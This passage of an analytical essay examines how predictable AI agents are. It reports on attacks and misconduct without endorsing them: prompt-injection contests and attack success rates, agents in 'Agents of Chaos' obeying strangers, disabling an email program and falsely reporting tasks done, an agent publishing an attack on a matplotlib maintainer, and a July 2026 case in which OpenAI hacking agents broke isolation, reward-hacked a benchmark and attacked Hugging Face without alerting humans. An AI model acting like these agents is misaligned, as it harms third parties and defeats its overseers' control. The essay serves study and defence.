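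Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. For attacks seeking forbidden actions rather than forbidden information, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so the comparison was not controlled, but the size of the gap suggests that agents are more vulnerable to attacks through outside text than to direct ones.

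The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe focused on indirect attacks and also required the agent's final answer to hide what had happened from the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, the user asks for his urgent emails, and a fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Because this attack sends nothing to anyone, an assistant could pass Willison's test and still let its user miss the deadline.

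These percentages don't measure the risk in ordinary use. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. But each had only one turn with the agent, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. The useful finding is that some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time.

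Attackers can also try again, though the gain from doing so is uneven. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and a hundred attempts 63 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The results fit much better if attacks never succeed in 37 of every 100 test scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance in the other 63. Those assumptions give success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, about 34 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred.

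Other assumptions might fit as well. But if this one is roughly right, the average rate doesn't describe any actual deployment, because a particular agent in a particular job is either fairly safe or will eventually be compromised by an attacker who keeps trying. Its deployer can find out which by attacking it repeatedly before release.

VentureBeat reports a sharper example of the same unevenness in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1 per cent.

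Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in another Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of what attackers will try, whereas real attackers choose the scenarios that suit them.

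Such progress isn't universal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a 2026 study of attacks on compliance documents that models write, covers five models in one narrow task. Attacks succeeded on average 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 between 0 and 5 per cent of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded far more often.

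Companies also differ in how much they publish about prompt injection. A VentureBeat comparison in May 2026 found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use and for repeated attempts at some of them, while OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks and Google published nothing on injection for its Gemini 3 models. Deployers therefore lack the figures to compare these models.

Few of the people responsible for these systems expect to stop prompt injection completely. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. When Anthropic launched a browser extension with Opus 4.5, it wrote that even a 1 per cent success rate for attacks was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. The National Cyber Security Centre considers it very possible that nobody will ever stop these attacks as completely as programmers can stop SQL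 injection, and it advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job.

### Is the model at fault?

A critic might reply that prompt injection is simply a defect of the model. A competent secretary who opens a letter telling her to post the office keys to a stranger doesn't post them. A model that follows such an instruction has failed to distinguish reading a command from receiving one, so the cause must lie in its weights. On this view, prompt injection is a problem of opacity, and complete interpretability would let engineers remove the defect.

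Models differ greatly in how well they resist similar prompt-injection attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. Developers now train models to resist these attacks. Reflection, for instance, included prompt-injection tasks in the safety training described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Monitoring a model's internal activity might also reveal attacks that its visible answers conceal, though Dziemian and colleagues leave this question open.

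But some attacks would succeed even against a model that distinguished perfectly between commands and information. Willison's thief tells the assistant that the user asked him to pass on a request, which is a claim rather than a command. The claim could be true, since people often pass on requests for one another. A good secretary would ask her employer, because nothing in the letter itself shows whether the claim is true. The payment program had the same difficulty with a stolen key. Interpretability explains how a model uses the text it receives, but it cannot supply a fact missing from that text.

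*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay mainly about people who misuse AI on purpose, makes this argument about phishing. A phishing email, which lures people to a harmful website, can look exactly like an ordinary one, because the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. The essay says its argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, which seems correct, since many injected instructions are crude enough for a better model to ignore. The argument is stronger for the remaining attacks, in which a plausible lie and an honest request contain the same words.

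Software outside the model also changes how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's browser tests for the extension, the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 13.8 per cent for the model alone and 1.9 per cent with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.5 the rate fell from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. Adding the safeguards lowered the rate more than switching to Opus 4.5 did, and a deployer can add safeguards without understanding either model.

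### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into using its powers for them. He advises assuming this will happen and limiting the consequences with ordinary software. He mentions a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is handling text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger isn't allowed to read the user's mail or send letters in the user's name, so an assistant reading a stranger's letter should be unable to do either.

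CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more elaborate version of the same idea. It separates planning from reading outside text. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program before any outside text arrives. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the details the plan needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It records where each piece of information came from and checks every tool call against written rules.

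Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to send the plumber the times when he is free on Thursday. The plan is to find the plumber's latest message, extract his reply address, look up Thursday in the diary and send the free times to that address. If the message also contains a request to forward password-reset emails, the assistant does not forward them, because the plan has no such step and the model that read the request cannot call a tool. The thief can then only corrupt a detail, for example by writing his own address where the plumber's should be. The interpreter tracks that the address came from an outside message, so a rule can stop it from sending diary entries there until the user confirms.

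This protection doesn't depend on how the model works. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the design in companies, notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box. A deployer who can't predict any of the model's outputs can still rule out a kind of harm, as they could with a spending limit in the payment program. This weakens the objection about the model's defects. Even if every successful injection began with a fault inside the model, the damage would depend on what the scaffold allowed the model's output to do, and people can read and change the scaffold.

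This protection works best for tasks whose steps are known in advance. If the user says "do whatever the landlord's letter asks", the steps depend on the letter, so the design must either refuse or ask the user to approve each one. Users who have to approve everything may soon stop reading what they approve. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets invoices go to any address doesn't protect them. The design also can't make a summary truthful if the original message is full of lies.

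*Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules. The approach helps only deployers who build their agents this way, and Willison points out that such designs do nothing for users who connect tools themselves.

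### What users add after release

OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own computers to connect a model of their choice to messaging services, tools, a memory and a task schedule. The user describes the agent's personality, habits and duties in text files, which the program adds to the model's input at every turn. The agent can also edit these files, including its own instructions. By default, the program prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention.

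In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break six such agents. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. Each had its own email, chat account and virtual computer, where it could run any command, in some cases with administrator's rights. No rule restricted its use of tools. The researchers impersonated people, manipulated the agents in conversation and planted instructions in material the agents would read.

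The study documents eleven cases in which they succeeded in some way. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Several reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed otherwise. In one case, an agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking whether the information was gone.

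The eleven cases show that these failures happen but not how often, because the researchers chose the cases and were trying to cause failures. The researchers also describe five attempts in which the agents did better, for example by refusing to help forge an email. The agents were not especially independent. They usually waited for detailed instructions, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software faults. A more reliable version of the same program would give its agents more opportunities to act unobserved.

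Most of these harms depended on a setting that someone had chosen. An agent without unrestricted command access cannot run a destructive command, whatever a stranger writes to it. Shapira and colleagues also warn against treating the identity a chat service displays as proof of authority, and ordinary software can check the account behind an order before accepting it. These precautions require no knowledge of Claude or Kimi, and neither model's developer could have taken them, because each owner decides who counts as the owner and what the agent may access.

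The files also bring back part of the problem Matthias saw in learning machines, because the agent's conduct can drift as it rewrites its own instructions. But the files are in plain language, unlike the weights of a neural network, so anyone can compare this week's version with last week's. It is still hard to predict how a given sentence will affect the agent's conduct months later, in a situation the sentence's author never imagined.

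### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to an article it had published accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that existing policy requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and that closing the request was routine. The agent later published an apology.

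Its operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up post on his website, The Shamblog. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its proposals, he usually told it to respond without asking him. He wrote that he neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. He had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

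The instruction file was mild compared with prompts written to make models misbehave. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down when it was right. It also contained a crude but clear rule against treating people badly, which on any ordinary reading forbade the article. Written rules like this influence a model's behavior but don't prevent violations. The operator said he didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added, and Shambaugh thinks the agent may have added some of them itself.

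Outsiders cannot verify the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. He supports the first explanation by citing a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts, with obvious factual errors, that appeared faster than a person could have written them. The evidence against it is that the operator stayed silent for six days and had an incentive to play down his part. Shambaugh was the article's target and the estimates are his alone, but he sets out the evidence on each side.

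If the most likely account is true, nobody, including the operator, foresaw which project would reject the agent's code or that the agent would respond by attacking a named volunteer. The kind of harm was much easier to foresee. The operator had given the agent strong opinions, a public blog and permission to respond as it liked, and an agent set up that way will sooner or later publish something unfair about somebody. He could have guarded against this by reading each post before it was published. He could also change the file, the permissions and the short messages, while matplotlib's maintainers could only react and the companies behind the models saw only fragments of what happened.

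He could also have acted once the article was public. By his own account, he responded to the criticism with one message telling the agent to act more professionally, and the agent kept running for another six days.

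## Interaction with other agents

When an agent deals only with other programs, its environment consists of rules that people wrote or trained. Anyone who knew all those rules would know the environment's probabilities as well as the agent's, and could in principle predict what the whole group will do. Simple arithmetic is enough for two pricing programs, but for some pairs of learning programs that look just as simple, predictions eventually become useless no matter how carefully they are calculated.

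### Two programs and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, quoted in Heer, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Eisen watched the prices and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's (Eisen, quoted in The Register, 2011).

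Each rule makes sense against a rival whose price stays fixed. If the rival charges $50, profnath's rule gives about $49.92, which wins any customer looking for the cheapest copy, and bordeebook's gives $63.53. Eisen presumed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

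Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every round. A starting price p becomes p × 1.268^n after n rounds, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 55 rounds, or less than two months at one round a day. If the cheaper new copy was profnath's, bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million when the researcher looked, and ten more rounds would raise that to $23.7 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

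The price explodes if, and only if, the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. Had bordeebook used 1.001, the price would have fallen by about 0.07 per cent a day. Neither seller's rule alone is enough to predict the result, but anyone who knew both could have predicted it by multiplying the two numbers, and Eisen worked out both as an outside observer.

The sellers didn't need to know each other's pricing rules to guard against this kind of harm. Recognizing that the other's price might respond to their own was enough to suggest a precaution, and either seller could have added a maximum price in one line of code. Deterministic programs also produced absurd prices in the Quoine case, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades in Singapore.

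### Two learners that never settle down

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied a pair of players who repeat rock-paper-scissors and learn as they go. Each player has a frequency for each of the three moves. If xᵢ is the frequency of move i, it changes at the rate

xᵢ × (payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix − the player's average payoff).

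Moves that do better than average become more common and the others become rarer. The equations leave nothing to chance.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both players score zero for a tie. Sato and colleagues change this so that a tie gives one player a small payoff ε and the other −ε. Their example is two broadcasters competing for a time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, but when both companies show the same kind of programme, more people watch the better-made one.

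In each simulation, the first player began with rock half the time and paper between 1 and 5 per cent of the time. When ε was zero, the players never settled on fixed frequencies but circled regularly. When ε was 0.25, starting with paper at 1, 2 or 3 per cent led to chaos, while 4 or 5 per cent led to regular motion. When ε was 0.5, the 4 per cent start became chaotic too. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that nobody can predict which kind of motion an arbitrary start will produce.

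### How far ahead prediction reaches

Chaos has a precise meaning here. Take two copies of the same system that start a tiny distance δ(0) apart. In a chaotic system, the distance grows on average as

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) × e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The number λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and *Chaos in reason* (2026), which applies these ideas to language models, treats a positive value as a defining mark of chaos. Nobody can measure a starting point perfectly, so an observer who knows the rules exactly still begins with some error δ(0). If she can tolerate an error of a, her prediction lasts for about

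T = (1/λ) × ln(a/δ(0)).

The largest exponent that Sato and colleagues found for ε = 0.25 was 0.049 per unit of the model's time. At that rate, an observer who knows the players' frequencies to one part in a million and can accept an error of 0.1 can forecast for about 235 units. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast to about 517 units, and each further million-fold improvement adds only another 282.

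With the runaway book price, a forecast that starts 1 per cent off is still only 1 per cent off when the price reaches $23 million. But the players' frequencies always stay between 0 and 1, so a growing error eventually makes the forecast useless.

Small errors can also come from the computer. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) notes that arithmetic with rounded numbers can give different results on different hardware, so a group of agents copied to another machine may not start in quite the same state as the original.

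Average payoffs remain predictable even in the chaotic game. Over a long time, every path gives the players the same average payoff as choosing each move a third of the time, although payoffs at a particular moment can be far from that average. So an observer could confidently forecast a broadcaster's average audience over many seasons without knowing what it will show on a given evening years from now.

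### Adding players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied larger groups in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Their players score each possible action by what it would have earned in earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less, and favour the actions with high scores. The payoffs are drawn at random and then stay fixed, and one parameter controls how opposed or aligned the players' interests are.

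Adding players made the system less likely to settle on a single outcome, and the calculation suggests that the range of settings that always leads to one shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In a two-player zero-sum game, chaos appeared only in the limit of extremely long memory of past rounds. With more than two players, it appeared over a range of shorter memories. Competing players with long memories tended towards chaos, while players with common interests tended to end up in one of several stable outcomes.

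The result for many players rests mostly on that approximate calculation, because simulating such large games is impractical. Ten players with ten actions each already require a hundred billion random payoffs. Random payoffs are also only a rough approximation of real ones, since companies design markets and workplaces partly to keep them stable. The models inside today's agents usually don't learn while they work, although their histories change. The paper is a good reason not to assume that a large group of agents will settle down, but it doesn't show whether a particular group will.

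### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, suddenly fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a news summary of the official report. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

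WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises an explanation of the crash. To protect an existing holding of shares, a trader decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that fed orders to the market at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes. The sale used up the available buyers, and high-speed trading firms, which had bought some of the contracts, began to sell aggressively too. Many traders then withdrew, and Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes how some securities traded at absurd prices with so few offers left.

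The danger lay in using volume as a guide, because volume can rise without any new buyers. High-speed firms were reselling contracts to one another, which counted as trading and told the program to sell faster. Suppose, to simplify, that other trading contributes a steady volume B each minute and that every contract the program sells changes hands k times in the next minute. If V is this minute's volume, the next minute's is

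B + 0.09 × k × V.

With k = 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. With k = 12, the multiplier is 1.08, and both volume and the program's sales keep growing. As with the book, the program's rule is the same in both cases, and the danger depends on what others do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses such loops as destabilising dynamics, which arise when systems adapt to one another.

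CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-mini contracts trade, disagreed with the regulators' explanation and defended the sale as a legitimate hedge and a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

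People disagreed for years about what caused the crash, even with detailed trading records, which suggests that anyone trying to predict it had little chance. But a program that sells regardless of price will obviously sell at terrible prices if buyers disappear, and a price limit would have addressed that. The SEC responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share after a sharp price move and work without any theory of why the price moved.

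Rens and Haller (2025), in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, cite the crash as a case where "AI-powered traders" made liability hard to determine. But the selling program in the regulators' account followed a simple percentage rule, so any responsibility gap the crash left was not due to that program being opaque.

### Letters that groups of models prefer

Language models add a new difficulty because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of these models develop preferences that single models lack. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025.

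The experiment was a naming game. At each step, the software picked two agents from a group at random, and each chose a letter from the same list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters. The instructions didn't mention a group, so the agents had no reason to aim for general agreement. Most groups had 24 members and chose from ten letters, though some had as many as 200. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

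Every model's groups came to agree on a single letter, and for three of the four models this took about 15 rounds. Since no letter is better than another, each ought to win about equally often, but some won much more often than others. With ten letters, this isn't evidence of a new group preference, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already favoured certain letters when tested alone. A cleaner experiment used only Q and M. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable preference in thousands of first choices, yet different groups of the same model tended to settle on the same letter.

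The researchers traced the cause by asking Llama 3.1 for its choice after different histories. It chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first move and 48.7 per cent on its second, both consistent with an even split, but 56.3 per cent on its third. Much of this third-move bias came from agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents succeeded with it more often and repeated it.

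The single model therefore did have a bias, but it showed only after certain histories. Testing the model's responses to two failed encounters would have revealed the bias, which a test of its first choice would have missed. Here, "absent in the individual" means that the model didn't show the bias when its memory was empty.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always insisted on the losing letter. The share of the group needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2. The Llama 3 groups in this test had 48 members, so 2 per cent is a single agent.

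### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models playing the naming game may be repeating what they read in training, since the game has a large scientific literature. When they described the set-up to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg also say that the software keeps only the last matched word after a success, which makes agreement almost automatic.

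*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, argues that agents which stuck to their first success would hinder general agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. It adds that the models, when questioned, assumed they faced a single partner, whereas published naming games mostly involve groups. It also argues that a memorised outcome would not explain why a stubborn minority can overturn it.

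The critique is strongest against the claim that the agreement was spontaneous, and it doesn't explain the preference for particular letters. The origin of the behaviour also matters less for prediction, because a developer would still have no warning of the first move if the model had learned to play this way from textbooks. The critique does affect how far the results carry over to real work, where agents may not recognise the situation as a game.

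### Predicting a group from one member

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) comes largely from the same team, so its support isn't independent, but it adds a useful method. With two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters, an agent's memory can have only 1,365 different contents. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for each of these, then used the probabilities to simulate groups. The results closely matched simulations that queried the model for every choice.

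One study tested eleven pairs of words on four models, including GPT-4o, with 1,000 simulated runs for each group of 24 agents. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference a model showed alone, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. A lone Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Alone, the four models had almost identical preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

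Larger groups were easier to predict. In GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose with group size from 63 per cent to 100 per cent. Chance early choices can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words offered. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

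This seems to contradict the finding that more players bring more chaos, but the naming game rewards agents for agreeing. Sanders and colleagues also found stable outcomes among players with long memories and common interests. Asking whether a group's members compete may therefore be more useful than asking how many there are.

Independent support comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, who used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In groups of 50, the software repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. Let m be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to +1 (everyone holds the first). For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

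P(m) = ½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1).

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures how much it favours the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Under this formula, groups of identical agents can settle on opposite majorities if they start from different balances of opinion. In a hypothetical case with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first opinion about 69 per cent of the time, so a tester would say that it leans that way. If everyone else holds the second opinion, it chooses the first only about 4 per cent of the time. The group's balance settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. A group that starts evenly split settles at m ≈ 0.98, where 99 per cent of agents hold the first opinion. A group that starts with everyone holding the second opinion settles near m ≈ −0.87, where about 6 per cent hold the first.

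For β = 2, a group can get stuck like this whenever h is below about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues used this kind of boundary to predict which real combinations would get stuck, and their simulations agreed. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the boundary predicted that groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs. One of these pairs was gender self-identification and biological sex classification. Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification, but groups that started strongly in favour of biological sex classification almost always stayed with it. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept the opinion those agents had pushed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always returned to renewables.

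So a developer could predict this danger by measuring both an agent's preference and how it responds to majorities, but not by measuring preference alone. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models agents that discuss a question together and finds a different kind of limit. Groups could move outside the range of opinions their members first expressed, but they settled within the range of the members' underlying beliefs, as the researchers reconstructed them.

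### When order matters

Formulas like these work because the agents choose between two options. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, studied free text instead, using two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For 200 rounds, one copy read the other's messages but did not influence it. At the lowest randomness setting, about 25 per cent of the reading copy's rounds fell into a category of output that made up only about 4 per cent when either copy ran alone.

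Recorded messages from a third copy of GPT-2 had much the same effect as a live partner. In this case the text caused the change, so a tester could have seen it by feeding that text to one copy, without building a group. But the tester would also have needed the right order. Given five prepared questions, one run of the model agreed that it is fun to hurt people. When the researchers reversed the order, so that a question about vaccines came first, the model answered the question about hurting people with one "Yes" followed by a string of "No". GPT-2 has no safety training, so its answers are weak evidence about current models, but the behavior of any agent that keeps its history can depend on order in this way.

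The order of encounters also makes a complete table of responses impractical. With ten letters instead of two, five remembered encounters can take ten billion forms. For agents that write to one another freely, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did, a forecast would need a short summary that still predicts their responses, as β and h do for two opinions.

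## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate closed environments, which were meant to keep them from reaching the internet or one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to do either.

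Two reports published on 26 August make this the best-documented case of a large group of agents doing something nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and is the main source on how the company trained the models and what it knew beforehand.

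### From a package store to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given software weakness to capture a hidden flag, as in the exercises that Irregular ran. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, an internal package store. The runs shared this store, which did not keep different users' activity separate.

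Many of the tasks have a flaw that the benchmark's designers did not intend: the named weakness cannot lead to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for another way to pass, and the store was one of the few things they could reach. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, worked out that other agents were using the store and left a request for ideas where those agents would find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

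Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the later work on the board went into getting around this check, and hundreds of agents spent days on it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

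Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought its servers might hold information about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed online and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to make the company's servers disclose internal data, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

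At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its own network, OpenAI first found evidence that its agents might be the attackers.

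### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted model use worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

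The investigators checked the records for completeness by picking random messages from the board and searching for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, this check suggested that the 285 or so transcripts OpenAI had first selected held only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI later put the figure at roughly 30 per cent, then supplied a much larger set. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They revised their account substantially after each visit, which is a reason to treat reports from the first weeks with caution.

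The main obstacle was the volume of the transcripts, many of which run to millions of tokens. The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although Sol was one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

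OpenAI had also locked away the other model, an internal research prototype that did most of the damage. The investigators could not rerun it under altered conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so their account of the causes relies on records, not experiments. Their brief did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The evidence on those points comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the answers look.

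### Causes in the model, the environment and the group

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The prototype rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI's review of its training records found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original got access to it and copied it. The agent received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on.

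Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the rules explains little of their behavior. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

The environment included impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may only be very hard. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. This is more than the share of unsolved tasks, so either some of the correct answers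 came by another route or the estimate is too high. In either case, the concentration of discussion on unsolved tasks is strong evidence that hopeless tasks drove agents to the board.

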